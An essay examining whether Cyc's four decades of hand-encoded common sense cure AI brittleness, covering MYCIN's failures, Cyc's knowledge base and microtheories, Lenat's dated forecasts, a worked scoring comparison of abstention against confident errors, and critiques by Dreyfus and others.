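# Does encoded common sense cure brittleness? The evidence from four decades of Cyc

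## Brittleness, common sense and the Cyc project

Cyc is an artificial intelligence project whose staff have spent some forty years writing down everyday knowledge by hand, in a form that a computer program can use to draw conclusions. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began it in Austin, Texas, in 1984 and worked on it until his death in 2023. Much of what his team wrote is so obvious that hardly anyone had written it down before, such as the fact that people have to be awake to eat, or that nobody remembers an event that has not happened yet.

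Lenat intended Cyc to remedy what AI researchers call brittleness, a system's tendency to fail on cases its builders did not foresee, often without detecting that they are beyond its competence. The AI programs of the early 1980s often did well on the problems their builders had in mind but failed, sometimes absurdly, on anything else. Lenat thought they failed because they had no common sense to fall back on, and that giving them enough of it would prevent such failures.

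### Expert systems and where they broke

These programs were mostly expert systems. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) defined an expert system as a program meant to capture what a specialist knows and can do. Builders wrote that knowledge as if-then rules. In the talk *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, Lenat said that they usually got a prototype running quickly and tried it on case after case. Whenever it gave a wrong answer, they asked the expert what had gone wrong and added a rule. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks, and that thousands of such systems had appeared within a decade.

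Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, in the 1970s. It advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. The physician typed single words or stock phrases to answer questions about the patient, the symptoms, the suspected organisms and the laboratory results, and the program recommended a course of antibiotics. Each of its rules paired a pattern with an action, which the program carried out when the pattern matched the data. McCarthy reports that MYCIN, used as its builders intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists working under the same constraints.

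McCarthy then supposes that the patient has cholera. Given the cholera bacterium in the intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then. McCarthy explains in a later part of the lecture, *Common Sense Knowledge*, that the damaged intestine keeps losing fluid while the antibiotic works, and that this loss is likely to be fatal.

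MYCIN had no rule that could have caught this, because its variables covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. The program also made no prognosis, so a physician could not use it to predict what would happen to the patient under a given treatment. It attached measures of uncertainty to its diagnoses, but these do not help with cholera, where the organism is not in doubt.

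The other stock example is the car with measles. Lenat and Feigenbaum present it as a hypothetical: given an old car with reddish spots, a program for diagnosing skin diseases "might decide" that the patient had measles. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), which Lenat co-wrote, gives a full dialogue and credits it to an earlier book by Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha. In this version the patient is a 1969 Chevrolet, and the program asks whether there are spots on the body, what colour they are, and whether there are more on the trunk than elsewhere. Told that the spots are reddish-brown and no more numerous on the trunk, it diagnoses measles. In Stanford Magazine's obituary of Lenat, *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023), the story has become something that happened to Lenat's own Chevy in the 1980s. None of these accounts names the program, so it is safer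 to treat the story as an illustration than as a recorded failure. It still illustrates a real weakness, because the program's questions assume a human patient and none of them tests that assumption.

Panton and colleagues add a more mundane example that seems more likely to occur in an office. A program approves a car loan for an 18-year-old applicant who is listed as having held the same job for twenty years. Someone probably mistyped two years, or 20 months, and any clerk would have noticed. Panton and colleagues point out that the same kind of slip could do far more harm in a hospital, if a typist swapped a patient's age and weight and the dose was calculated from those figures.

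### Two faults under one name

*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), which announced the project to other AI researchers, opens with a passage from McCarthy's lecture. McCarthy used "brittle" to mean that expert systems are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had contemplated, and that they usually "don't recognize their own limitations". These are different faults, though people tend to conflate them, and MYCIN had both.

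Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was complete, so somebody would have had to add the new bacterium and its rules by hand. Until then, MYCIN would return "unrecognized response", as it did for any bacterium it did not have on file. This failure of scope is fairly harmless, because the physician learns at once that the program cannot help. The cholera bacterium, however, was on file, so MYCIN produced a recommendation in its usual form, with no indication that the most urgent part of the treatment was missing.

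McCarthy asked experts in the field whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors. Some said yes, provided somebody kept the database current with new tests, diseases and drugs. Others said the program was not even close to usable outside experiments, because it could not detect its own limitations. A bigger or more current database would satisfy the first group, but not obviously the second.

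In the questions that follow *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the lecture, McCarthy says that the physician has the job of supplying common sense, and that whether MYCIN must have some too "is not clear". An earlier draft, *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), makes the general point that until programs have some common sense, a human will have to use their own to judge whether a program is usable in a given situation. The harm from a brittle answer therefore depends a good deal on who or what acts on it. A doctor who reads the tetracycline recommendation will replace the lost fluids anyway, whereas an automatic drug dispenser would not.

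The opposite of brittleness is graceful degradation, in which a system gets worse gradually, and stops or asks for help, as conditions move away from those expected. Lenat and Feigenbaum describe an expert system as operating on a high plateau of competence until it reaches the edge of its knowledge, where it drops straight to "ultimate incompetence". They concede that people fall off too, but from a much broader plateau and less steeply. A dermatologist would send the Chevrolet to a garage, and when faced with an unfamiliar tropical rash may offer a vaguer opinion or refer the patient to a colleague.

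### What Cyc contains

Lenat and colleagues (1985) described common sense as the knowledge that an encyclopedia would assume its reader already had, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once. In *CYC*, a progress report, Lenat (1995) adds that when a lump of peanut butter is cut in half, each half is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. McCarthy's 1983 draft defines common sense more broadly, as thinking that combines general knowledge with the facts of a particular situation to decide what to do. The difference matters for Cyc because its staff could write the knowledge down, but the ability to apply it at the right moment had to come from another part of the system.

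The written part is the knowledge base, a store of statements about the world in a form from which a program can draw conclusions. Each statement in it is an assertion, which may be a fact or a rule. The inference engine is the program that derives conclusions from the assertions. Suppose the knowledge base holds these:

- A Chevrolet is a car.
- Cars are inanimate objects.
- Inanimate objects don't get diseases.
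- Measles is a disease.

An inference engine can conclude from these four assertions that the Chevrolet does not have measles. Panton and colleagues show Cyc using very similar reasoning to conclude that the Earth can't run a marathon, because inanimate objects can't. The diagnostic program also needs a record that the patient is a Chevrolet, and something must trigger the check before the diagnosis goes out.

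Few statements about everyday life hold without exception. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, though a surgeon can see a heart during an operation. Cyc therefore stores most of its general knowledge as default rules, which count as true unless something known about the case overrides them. When rules conflict, the inference engine gathers the arguments for and against a conclusion and weighs them. Lenat's team at first gave each assertion a numerical degree of certainty. According to Lenat's 1995 report, they stopped because nobody knew the real probabilities, and having dozens of people make up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules soon became unmanageable.

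Some statements, such as "Dracula is a vampire" and "There are no vampires", contradict each other only when their contexts are ignored. Cyc handles this by placing each assertion in one or more contexts, which it calls microtheories. The assertions in a microtheory share a set of assumptions. For example, "Fluorine is a gas" is true in a microtheory that assumes ordinary temperature and pressure at the Earth's surface. Assertions within a microtheory must be consistent with one another, but they may contradict assertions in other microtheories.

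Cycorp, the company that now owns Cyc, advertises more than 1,100 "inference engines". Most would be better described as specialised reasoners, fast routines that each handle one kind of problem, such as looking up a fact in a database or following a chain of categories from Chevrolet to car to inanimate object.

### Forty years of work

Lenat left Stanford in 1984 to start Cyc at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium. The 1985 paper sets out a ten-year plan in which a small team would first encode about 400 encyclopedia articles, as different from one another as possible, and whatever the articles' writers had taken for granted. Then 10 to 50 people would add the remaining 30,000 or so articles, mostly by copying the nearest existing entry and editing it. In the talk quoted earlier, from about 1986, Lenat estimated that the decade's work would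 take 250 person-years and that a child's common sense amounted to half a million facts.

By November 1995 the team had spent about 100 person-years and entered roughly a million assertions, using a vocabulary of about 100,000 concepts. Lenat wrote that Cyc was reaching "closure", and he had high hopes that it would soon support programs that learn and read for themselves. That year the project moved from MCC to Cycorp, a new company Lenat had founded to continue it.

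Outsiders found Cyc hard to judge. Stanford Magazine reported in 2002 that many people remained sceptical partly because few had seen the system in action, and that a free, slimmed-down version, OpenCyc, would give the public its first chance to assess it. OpenCyc came out, but Cycorp later discontinued it. Public evaluations of the full system remain scarce.

In 2016 a firm named Lucid set out to sell Cyc. Asked why now, Lenat told MIT Technology Review, in *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), that part of the reason was "the doneness of Cyc". He added, "Not that there's nothing else to do", but said most of what remained belonged to particular fields such as finance or oncology. Even with that qualification, the claim is bold because it implies that the general layer, which has to cope with cases nobody planned for, was more or less complete.

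Lenat died on 31 August 2023. Erdem (2023), in *Douglas B. Lenat*, a notice to fellow researchers in knowledge representation, quotes the *New York Times* as saying that Cyc had taken over 2,000 person-years of work and had over 25 million rules. Cycorp gives the same round figure of 25 million for explicitly stated assertions, and counts 1.5 million concepts. Cycorp is also the only source here for costs, and says that $100 million went into Cyc in the first decade and "hundreds of millions" over three decades and more.

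These numbers work out to roughly 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995, and 12,500 over the whole period to 2023. Lenat had expected new knowledge to become much easier to add as the store grew, but on this crude measure it became only a little easier. The person-years presumably include a lot of programming and work for customers. Lenat also warned in 1995 that the exact number of assertions was a red herring. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and one assertion that different professions are normally practised separately saved the team from adding a million more, such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". A count of assertions doesn't measure how much a system can conclude, or how often the conclusion is the one a case needs.

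The company is still in business. On its website in 2026, it offers "Machine Reasoning AI" to large organisations, suggests uses such as hospital operations and supply chains, and contrasts its codified knowledge with "patterns and statistics". Knees (2026), in *Linas Labor*, a column in the German business paper *Handelsblatt*, called the rule-writing a labour of Sisyphus that might now help make AI models more accurate.

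### Three ways to meet an unfamiliar case

A system that meets a case its builders did not foresee may get it right, abstain, or commit a confident error. To abstain is to decline to answer or act instead of guessing. A confident error is a wrong answer or action given with no sign of doubt. MYCIN's "unrecognized response" was a crude abstention, and the cholera prescription was a confident error. For the 18-year-old with twenty years in the job, the best available outcome is for the system to abstain by holding the loan and asking the applicant to check the form.

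Counting only right answers treats an abstention and a confident error as equally bad. Suppose three invented systems each face 100 unforeseen cases. A answers everything, B declines when in doubt, and C declines everything. A confident error carries a penalty of 20 units, and an abstention carries a penalty of 1 for the time of whoever has to take over the case.

| System | Right | Abstains | Wrong | Loss |
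|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 × 20 = 800 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 5 | 45 × 1 + 5 × 20 = 145 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 × 1 = 100 |

A is right more often than B but loses more than five times as much. B's advantage doesn't depend on the figure of 20. A makes 35 more errors than B and abstains 45 fewer times, so B loses less whenever the penalty for an error is more than about 1.3 times the penalty for an abstention.

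But C, which is useless, beats both. Unless the scoring gives some credit for right answers, the best policy is to switch the machine off. With one unit of credit for each right answer, A scores −740, B −95 and C −100, so B is narrowly the best. With this scoring, answering beats abstaining only when the chance of error is below about 9.5 per cent. B is just under that limit, with 5 errors in the 55 cases it answers, or 9.1 per cent.

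The same arithmetic applies to systems that pick up everyday knowledge without anyone writing it out. A language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text, picks it up as a by-product of that training. Another example is a world model, which predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. Engineers now usually train world models on data.

Encoded common sense would count as a cure for brittleness only if it led to fewer serious failures on unforeseen cases and the added knowledge caused the improvement. The people who write the knowledge must not have seen the test cases. Anyone who has heard the Chevrolet story can add a rule that rejects cars, and the program will always pass that test, but it may still diagnose a bicycle with a disease. (Lenat used to joke that MYCIN, if asked to treat a broken bicycle, would report what kind of meningitis it had.)

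Showing that general knowledge caused an improvement requires a comparison, most naturally between runs of the same program on the same cases with and without that knowledge. Otherwise the improvement might have come from better specialist rules, a clearer interface, or a human who quietly caught the mistakes.

More knowledge can also lower a system's score, because it lets the system answer more questions, including some on which it would do better to abstain. Suppose new assertions let B answer 20 cases on which it used to abstain, and it gets 18 right and 2 wrong. B now has 68 right answers instead of 50, but its score falls from −95 to −97.

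## Lenat's case for writing common sense down

Lenat's argument starts from what people do when their specialist knowledge runs out. Lenat and Feigenbaum describe an engineer who has to repair an unfamiliar circuit. She can try general electronics, or whatever she remembers about the same manufacturer's other products. If that fails, she can picture the current as water and look for leaks, switch the device off and on, or hit it. She might even think back to the last few times her car broke down. These methods are all weaker than knowing the circuit, but she has many of them, and one may work.

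Lenat and Feigenbaum call the general claim the Breadth Hypothesis. They argue that to perform intelligently, a problem solver often has to fall back on more and more general knowledge, or draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. They think these abilities matter most in unexpected situations. If the hypothesis is right, expert systems are brittle because they lack broader knowledge to use when their specialist rules fail, and the remedy is to add that knowledge.

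In another of their examples, somebody accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a factory's milling machine. Most people would realise, without ever having thought about such an accident, that the machine can still take large parts but not small ones that might fall through the hole. A typical scheduling program would have only one level of detail built in, so it could not work out which jobs the damaged machine can still do. It lacks very ordinary knowledge about holes, sizes and falling.

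The evidence for the hypothesis was indirect, as Lenat and Feigenbaum more or less admit. Their evidence was much stronger for an older principle, that a program performs a hard task well mainly because of what it knows about that particular task. Feigenbaum had helped to build Dendral, which works out a molecule's structure from measurements. For one formula, topology alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Knowledge of chemical bonds, mass spectrometry and basic chemistry cut these to 1,074,648, and rules for reading one more kind of measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, left a single candidate. The most specialised rules made the largest proportional cut, so Dendral does not support breadth. For breadth, Lenat and Feigenbaum point mainly to programs for understanding language and for learning, which had stalled for lack of general knowledge. Those failures show that narrow programs get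 stuck, but they don't show that broad ones would do better.

The argument about analogy was weaker still. Lenat and colleagues suggest that a doctor who is stuck might see the disease as an enemy, and so think of containing the infection, or of giving it a small opening to learn how it behaves. Lenat and Feigenbaum argue that such comparisons can work because many things in the world have common causes, so two things with some unexplained similarities probably share others. But Lenat and colleagues concede that examples that don't look contrived are hard to find. They also warn that an analogy may be powerful in one situation and a "fatal trap" in a nearly identical one, and give the example of treating nuclear weapons like conventional weapons. A program that reasons by analogy could therefore give a confident wrong answer where a narrower program would have given none.

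### Deriving the exceptions to a rule

Lenat and colleagues work through an example of how general knowledge could help an expert system. In it, a specialist building a diagnostic program enters the rule that if a patient answers yes when a doctor asks "do you have x?", then the patient has x.

The rule works in most cases, but sooner or later it contributes to a wrong diagnosis, perhaps because a patient lied. The builder then adds an exception for things people lie about, and has to list them: insanity in the family, illegal drugs, country of birth and so on. The builder can easily leave something off the list, and it goes out of date as new diseases give people new things to be embarrassed about.

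Lenat and colleagues think builders of such systems suffer from an illusion. The rule makes sense to them because they already know what doctors, patients and interviews are. For the program, the interview is just an operation that returns "yes", "no" or "unknown", like a laboratory test. The builder could rename the operation F083 without changing what the program does.

With Cyc, the builder first has to connect each term to the knowledge base. Starting from the most general category, the builder browses down through processes and communication, and files the interview question as a kind of querying. Cyc already has entries for communicating and remembering, which querying involves, and these entries include three constraints:

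- The person who receives a message can understand it.
- The person who sends the message wants to send it.
- People remember accurately what they need to remember.

The rest is automatic. Someone requests all the ways in which the interview question can fail, and Cyc proceeds as follows:

1. It finds no such list under the interview question, so it looks up how to compute one. The method is to combine the ways in which each step of the action can fail.
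2. It assembles the steps from the more general actions. The doctor puts a question to the patient, the patient recalls the answer and replies, and the doctor has to remember what the reply signifies.
3. It finds no list of failures for these steps either, and looks up how to compute that. The method is to take the constraints on each step and negate them.
4. It collects the negated constraints and returns them as exceptions to the rule.

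The three constraints produce six exceptions, because the doctor and the patient both send messages and both have to remember something. The patient may have misunderstood the question, or the doctor may have misunderstood the reply. The doctor may not have wanted to ask the real question, or the patient may not have wanted to give the true answer. The patient may have misremembered the answer, or the doctor may have misremembered what it meant.

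Cyc could then use other knowledge to prune the list. For example, doctors provide a service to patients, so the doctor probably didn't mean to mislead. A fuller knowledge base would also produce more exceptions, such as a deaf patient whose silence the doctor takes for "I don't know". Lenat and colleagues expected later additions to describe increasingly unlikely events, and accepted that no such list could be complete.

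This example illustrates the design but does not test it. Lenat and colleagues chose both the rule and the fragments of the knowledge base to show. They report no comparison of a diagnostic program with and without the derived exceptions, so the example does not show how many wrong diagnoses Cyc would have prevented.

The exception "unless the patient didn't want to tell the truth" covers far more than a list of embarrassing topics and will not go out of date, but the program can't use it without a reason to suspect that this patient is lying about this symptom. It would need to know what people tend to be ashamed of, which brings back something like the original list, though perhaps in a more general form. Without such knowledge, the program could at best suggest that the doctor ask again, which would be a modest kind of graceful degradation if it didn't happen after every question.

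### Arguments instead of proofs

Rules with so many possible exceptions call for a kind of reasoning in which a conclusion can be withdrawn. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, a paper that also proposes joining Cyc to language models, show how this works in Cyc. Their example is a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? They supply six pieces of common sense:

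- People love their children.
- A daughter is one of a person's children.
- For a human being, a first step is a significant achievement.
- Anyone who sees something happen knows who is doing it and what they are doing.
- People are happy to learn that someone they love has achieved something significant.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

To show that the person is smiling, the inference engine first assumes that the person is not. It then combines statements two at a time. Daughters are children and people love their children, so this person loves the daughter. The person sees the step, and so knows that someone they love has achieved something. It follows that the person is happy and therefore smiling. This contradicts the starting assumption, which the engine rejects. Anyone who asks why Cyc gave its answer can read the whole chain of reasoning.

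This is a strong argument but not a mathematical proof, because most of the six statements are default rules, which are only usually true. Lenat and Marcus warn that errors become more likely when a chain of such rules is long. If each of the six held in 95 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold together in only about 74 per cent. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and for one of those to hold 90 per cent of the time, each step would have to hold in about 99.9 per cent of cases. These estimates are too pessimistic, since some steps are true by definition (a daughter is always a child) and a conclusion may be true even when one argument for it fails. But Cyc cannot make such estimates itself, because it keeps no probabilities for most of its rules.

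Now suppose the daughter is walking towards the top of a staircase. A rule about small children and stairs would supply an argument that the parent is not smiling. Cyc chooses between the two arguments by applying further rules, one of which favors the more specific argument.

Lenat and Marcus illustrate this with Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria, according to the example, mainly speak Basque. Cyc gives the argument from Vitoria more weight than the argument from Spain or the very general argument that few people anywhere speak Basque. In fact, most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home, so Cyc would probably be wrong about Fred. Favoring specific arguments is sensible, but it lets one mistaken assertion about a special case override a sound general rule.

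The staircase changes Cyc's answer only if the knowledge base has a suitable assertion about stairs and someone has entered the fact that the stairs are there. When a relevant fact is missing, Cyc gives the ordinary answer.

Microtheories offer some protection against this, because each one records its assumptions. In Lenat's 1995 report, the rule about seeing people's noses belongs to a context that assumes adequate light and sighted, more or less healthy people, while in the context of total darkness you can't see anything. When Cyc moves an assertion from one context to another, it has to attach any assumptions the two don't share. Contexts can also inherit from broader ones. According to Lenat and Marcus, the context for Canadian professional hockey inherits from those for Canadian sports, hockey and the real world, among others. About 10,000 contexts have their own names.

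This looks like a promising answer to the car with measles. If the diagnostic program's rules belonged to a microtheory that assumed a human patient, the Chevrolet would violate a written assumption, and the program could stop. But this works only if somebody has written the assumption down. Lenat and Marcus remark that one could describe even a single car accident endlessly, down to the position of each blade of grass, and that nearly all of it will never be worth stating. They are surely right most of the time, but the approach runs into trouble when an unstated detail turns out to matter.

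### One rule in place of a hundred million

Lenat argued that much of common sense follows from a far smaller number of general statements. This was his reply to the objection that there is too much of it to write down.

Lenat and Marcus ask how Cyc can tell that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are different individuals. Recording such facts for each pair of individuals would take more than 10^20 entries. It would be better to have a rule that no mouse is a moose. But there are about 10,000 common types of living things, and 10,000 times 10,000 gives on the order of a hundred million rules of this kind. (Counting each pair once would halve the number, which hardly helps.)

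Cyc's staff instead pointed the system to the Linnaean classification, which arranges living things into nested groups, or taxa, and added one rule. The rule was to assume that two taxa have no members in common unless a chain of links shows that one is a kind of the other. Mice are not a kind of moose, or vice versa, so no mouse is a moose. Lenat and Marcus say that such generalising kept the work on Cyc to a few million person-hours instead of a trillion. This fits their figure of 2,000 person-years, or about four million hours at 2,000 hours a year.

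The saving depends on the classification being complete. If somebody forgot the link from beagles to dogs, the same rule would lead Cyc to conclude that no beagle is a dog, and this false answer would look just like a correct one.

Cyc's staff looked for this kind of generality everywhere. One of them might start from a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that the head belongs to the horse, since barns don't have heads. The staff member would then try to generalise "horses have heads" as far as possible, here to "animals have heads". Similarly, "different horses don't share a leg" becomes "different physical objects don't share physical parts". Saying that different objects share nothing would go too far, because they may well have the same owner or price. A software tool helped staff to generalise, but a person had to judge where to stop.

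Lenat and colleagues had noticed the benefit by 1985. Their first entry for irrigation included a long description of how the process works. They moved nearly all of it to more general entries, first for conducting water, then for conducting fluids, and finally for transporting anything. After that, they quickly added evaporation, clouds and rain, because each is another form of transport.

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that full breadth would take about a million "frames", a frame being the entry for one concept. They cite three estimates:

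- 30,000 encyclopedia articles at 30 frames each make 900,000.
- A Japanese dictionary project allowed one frame for each of 200,000 words in each of a few languages.
- The AI researcher Marvin Minsky assumed that people store four new entries in long-term memory per hour from birth to adulthood. With the 200,000 hours that Lenat and Feigenbaum allow up to age 21, this gives 800,000.

They reckoned that Cyc could manage with 20 to 50 per cent of the total. Each estimate depends on a guess, such as 30 frames per article, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lenat and Feigenbaum also mention that counting connections between brain cells gives a much larger number, but they set it aside because nobody knew how the brain stores memories in those connections.

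### Why learning had to wait

Writing even a million entries by hand is a dismal prospect, and it was not Lenat's first choice. He had earlier worked on programs that learn. The first, AM, applied a few hundred rules of thumb to about 100 simple mathematical concepts and produced hundreds of results he had not expected. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of computing time in half a dozen fields. Both eventually stopped making useful discoveries. Lenat and Feigenbaum blame the small amount of knowledge the programs started with, and compare them to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. They argue that a learner who knows very little has no good way to tell which new generalisations are worth keeping.

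Learning from books seemed to face a similar obstacle, because a program would need common sense to understand them. Lenat and Feigenbaum give the example "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death, but the text states neither. Lenat's 1995 report adds the case of police who arrested demonstrators "because they feared violence". To determine who feared violence, a program already needs some knowledge of police and demonstrators. Since a program could not easily acquire such knowledge by reading, Lenat saw no alternative to writing the first million assertions by hand.

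Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed three stages. People would first build a large knowledge base by hand, at a roughly constant rate. Once the program had enough knowledge, it would learn faster through reading and conversation, and people would only have to help. When it reached the limits of human knowledge, it would make discoveries of its own.

Babies are a difficult case for this argument because they seem to start from nothing. Lenat and Feigenbaum reply that evolution has given babies brains well suited to learning simple facts about the world, and senses that filter what comes in. This is reasonable, but if it is true, a learner with the right structure might not need a million written assertions. They have little patience with the idea that an artificial neural network could be such a learner, and include "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of things that people wish were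 true.

This part of Lenat's case has aged worst. Lenat wrote in his 1995 report that statistics do not resolve questions like the one about the police. Language models, which learn statistical patterns from text, now routinely resolve such sentences without a hand-written knowledge base. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that the chatbots of 2023 could converse about almost anything, which Cyc could not. Lenat was therefore wrong about how a machine could learn to read. He may still have been right that written knowledge makes a system less brittle, because that claim does not depend on how the system learned to read.

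### Predictions with dates

Lenat was unusually willing to attach dates and numbers to his claims. The table sets his main forecasts against what happened.

| Source | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat and colleagues, 1985 | Staff encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles in about 150 person-years | 1993 | Lenat's 1995 report counts assertions and gives no number of articles |
| Lenat and colleagues, 1985 | New common-sense entries fall from dozens per article to about 0.1 | After the first few thousand articles | Lenat wrote in 1995 that Cyc was reaching "closure", but gave no rate |
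| Lenat and colleagues, 1985 | Many expert systems "hook in" to Cyc, and products follow | Mid to late 1990s | In 2016 a new company was still in talks with prospective users |
| Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987 | Under a million frames bring a significant gain in performance, for about 200 person-years and $50 million | About 1997 | Cycorp puts the first decade's cost at $100 million; the work had taken 2,000 person-years by 2023 |
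| Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987 | After a decade of hand entry and a decade of reading, the system has human-level breadth and depth | Mid-2000s | Staff were still writing assertions by hand in 2023 |
| Lenat's 1995 report | Reading and machine learning take over much of the collecting | From the mid-1990s | As above |

MIT Technology Review reported that Lucid, the company in the third row, was working with the Cleveland Clinic on a system to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and the system was meant to return suitable patients with its reasons for choosing them. Cyc did find practical uses, but for this one Lucid had to add new information to the knowledge base and build a new interface, rather than simply hook an expert system into Cyc.

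The shift from writing to reading is the clearest test of Lenat's forecasts. Lenat and Marcus say that software tools had sped up the work, but staff still wrote each assertion and checked by hand whether it was true by default and general enough, and which microtheories it belonged in. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) concludes that Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came.

The overrun is only weak evidence against the Breadth Hypothesis, because a knowledge base could take ten times as long as planned and still cure brittleness. These misses count more heavily against Lenat's claim that learning would accelerate once a program knew enough. He had put that threshold at about a million assertions. Cyc had roughly that many by 1995, but people were still writing them nearly thirty years later.

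In his 1995 report, Lenat recalls starting Cyc "knowing we had little chance of success" but seeing no alternative. The profile *Doug Lenat* quotes him as saying that few people ever get a 2 to 10 per cent chance of dramatically changing how the world works, and that anyone who does should take it. With odds that low, missed deadlines don't show that he was wrong to try.

Lenat and colleagues also planned to test whether Cyc worked by connecting it to expert systems and other programs and measuring how much these improved. If they did not improve, the team wrote, Cyc might not yet have passed the "knee of the curve", and they might have to wait until it was nearly its final size. That was a fair excuse in 1985, but much less so by 2016, when Lenat was speaking of "the doneness of Cyc".

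## The case that written rules cannot cure brittleness

Some of Cyc's critics thought more time and money would not help, because written statements were the wrong remedy for brittleness. Much of the debate took place in the 1990s, after Lenat and Guha published a book about the system. Guha and Lenat (1993) answered reviewers in a 26-page paper, *Re: CycLing Paper Reviews*.

In 1990 Lenat and Guha put Cyc's chance of success at 50 to 60 per cent, and they hoped that even a failure might show whether symbolic AI was flawed. But the philosopher Jack Copeland warns in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997) that the project might collapse simply because the task is so hard, which would reveal little about its assumptions. It therefore matters whether critics argue that written rules cannot cure brittleness or only that the cure would take a great deal of work.

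### Exceptions without end

Nobody can list all the exceptions to an everyday rule, a difficulty that AI researchers call the qualification problem. This suggests that adding rules to a knowledge base lets it handle more situations, but that it will always fail in some others.

David Auerbach, in a *Nautilus* article excerpted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, gives "Cats have four legs" as an example of a rule with exceptions. Some cats have three legs, and a mutant somewhere may have five. Auerbach writes that the work on Cyc snowballed because its staff had to specify the exceptions as well as the rules.

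The three-legged cat is a less damaging example than it looks. A default rule needs no list of exceptions, because a vet can record that a particular cat has three legs, overriding the default. The difficulty comes when the missing leg later matters to another rule whose author wasn't thinking about three-legged cats.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argues in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) that common sense consists mainly of know-how, the skills people have for dealing with things and with each other, and he doubts that facts and rules can capture it. One of his examples comes from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described a society in which people exchange gifts. Anyone who receives a gift must wait and then give something different in return, because handing back an identical object at once amounts to a refusal. The right delay and object depend on the occasion, but members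 of the society normally just see what to do.

Someone who has mastered a gift-giving custom can introduce a new kind of gift, or a new occasion for giving one, that others later recognise as exactly right. Dreyfus argues that a knowledge base without this skill could not make sense of the innovation. The new gift is a good example of an unforeseen case because it breaks the written conventions and is still correct.

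Dreyfus also relies on his brother Stuart's account of expertise, in which beginners at chess follow rules about material and control of the centre, while a grandmaster usually just sees the right move. Feigenbaum had argued that people who once learned a rule for tying their shoelaces must still follow it unconsciously. Dreyfus replies that, by the same reasoning, anyone who learned to cycle with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

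Even if Dreyfus is right about people, a machine might do the same job differently. He concedes that nobody has proved the common sense problem is unsolvable. He argues that every attempt had run into unexpected difficulties, and that there was no good reason to expect the next one to succeed.

A knowledge base can get much better even if the exceptions never run out. If each doubling in size removed a fifth of the cases it gets wrong (an invented rate), growing from 1 million to 25 million assertions, as Cyc did, would remove about 64 per cent of them, though some would always remain. The qualification problem therefore rules out a complete set of rules, which Lenat and his colleagues never promised, but not a large reduction in failures.

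It does make the remaining failures hard to detect. A program could abstain whenever no rule fits the case, but in the cholera example MYCIN's rules did fit, and the program contained nothing that cast doubt on them.

### Words that connect only to other words

Lenat and his colleagues had complained that the terms in an expert system mean nothing to the program. Some critics thought the same was true of Cyc.

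Yuret's review of Cyc, *The binding roots of symbolic AI* (1996), illustrates brittleness with Zookeeper, a textbook program whose rules mention animals that fly and lay eggs. The program can't determine whether an animal touches the ground while flying, or where its eggs are before it lays them. Yuret notes that any five-year-old could answer both questions just from understanding the words. Cyc's remedy was to connect "fly" and "lay" to many more assertions. But those assertions are also made of symbols, so adding them doesn't give the system any contact with actual birds.

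The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made this kind of objection in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopaedia* (1991), a response to Lenat and Feigenbaum. Smith favoured a "situated" approach, in which a statement's meaning depends partly on the circumstances in which someone uses it.

Dreyfus makes a related point with one of Lenat's own examples: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Lenat had asked how a program could tell whether "it" means the dog or the window, and what would change if Mary instead smashed it or pressed her nose up against it. Dreyfus thinks readers answer by imagining themselves in Mary's place, because they know from experience how to get closer to something on the other side of a barrier. Lenat's answer was that Cyc needs only a description of perception, emotion and movement that is detailed enough for it to reason about people who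 have them. Dreyfus quotes this answer and calls it dogmatic.

In a television debate edited together from separate interviews, the reply to Dreyfus was the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, but she acquired common sense from books people read to her. Dreyfus answers that Madeleine still had feelings, social skills and a body that moved in the world, and may have needed them to understand the books.

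Language models have since weakened this part of Dreyfus's argument. They have never had bodies, but they routinely identify what "it" refers to in sentences like the one about Mary. This suggests that a system can handle a good deal of language about bodies without having a body.

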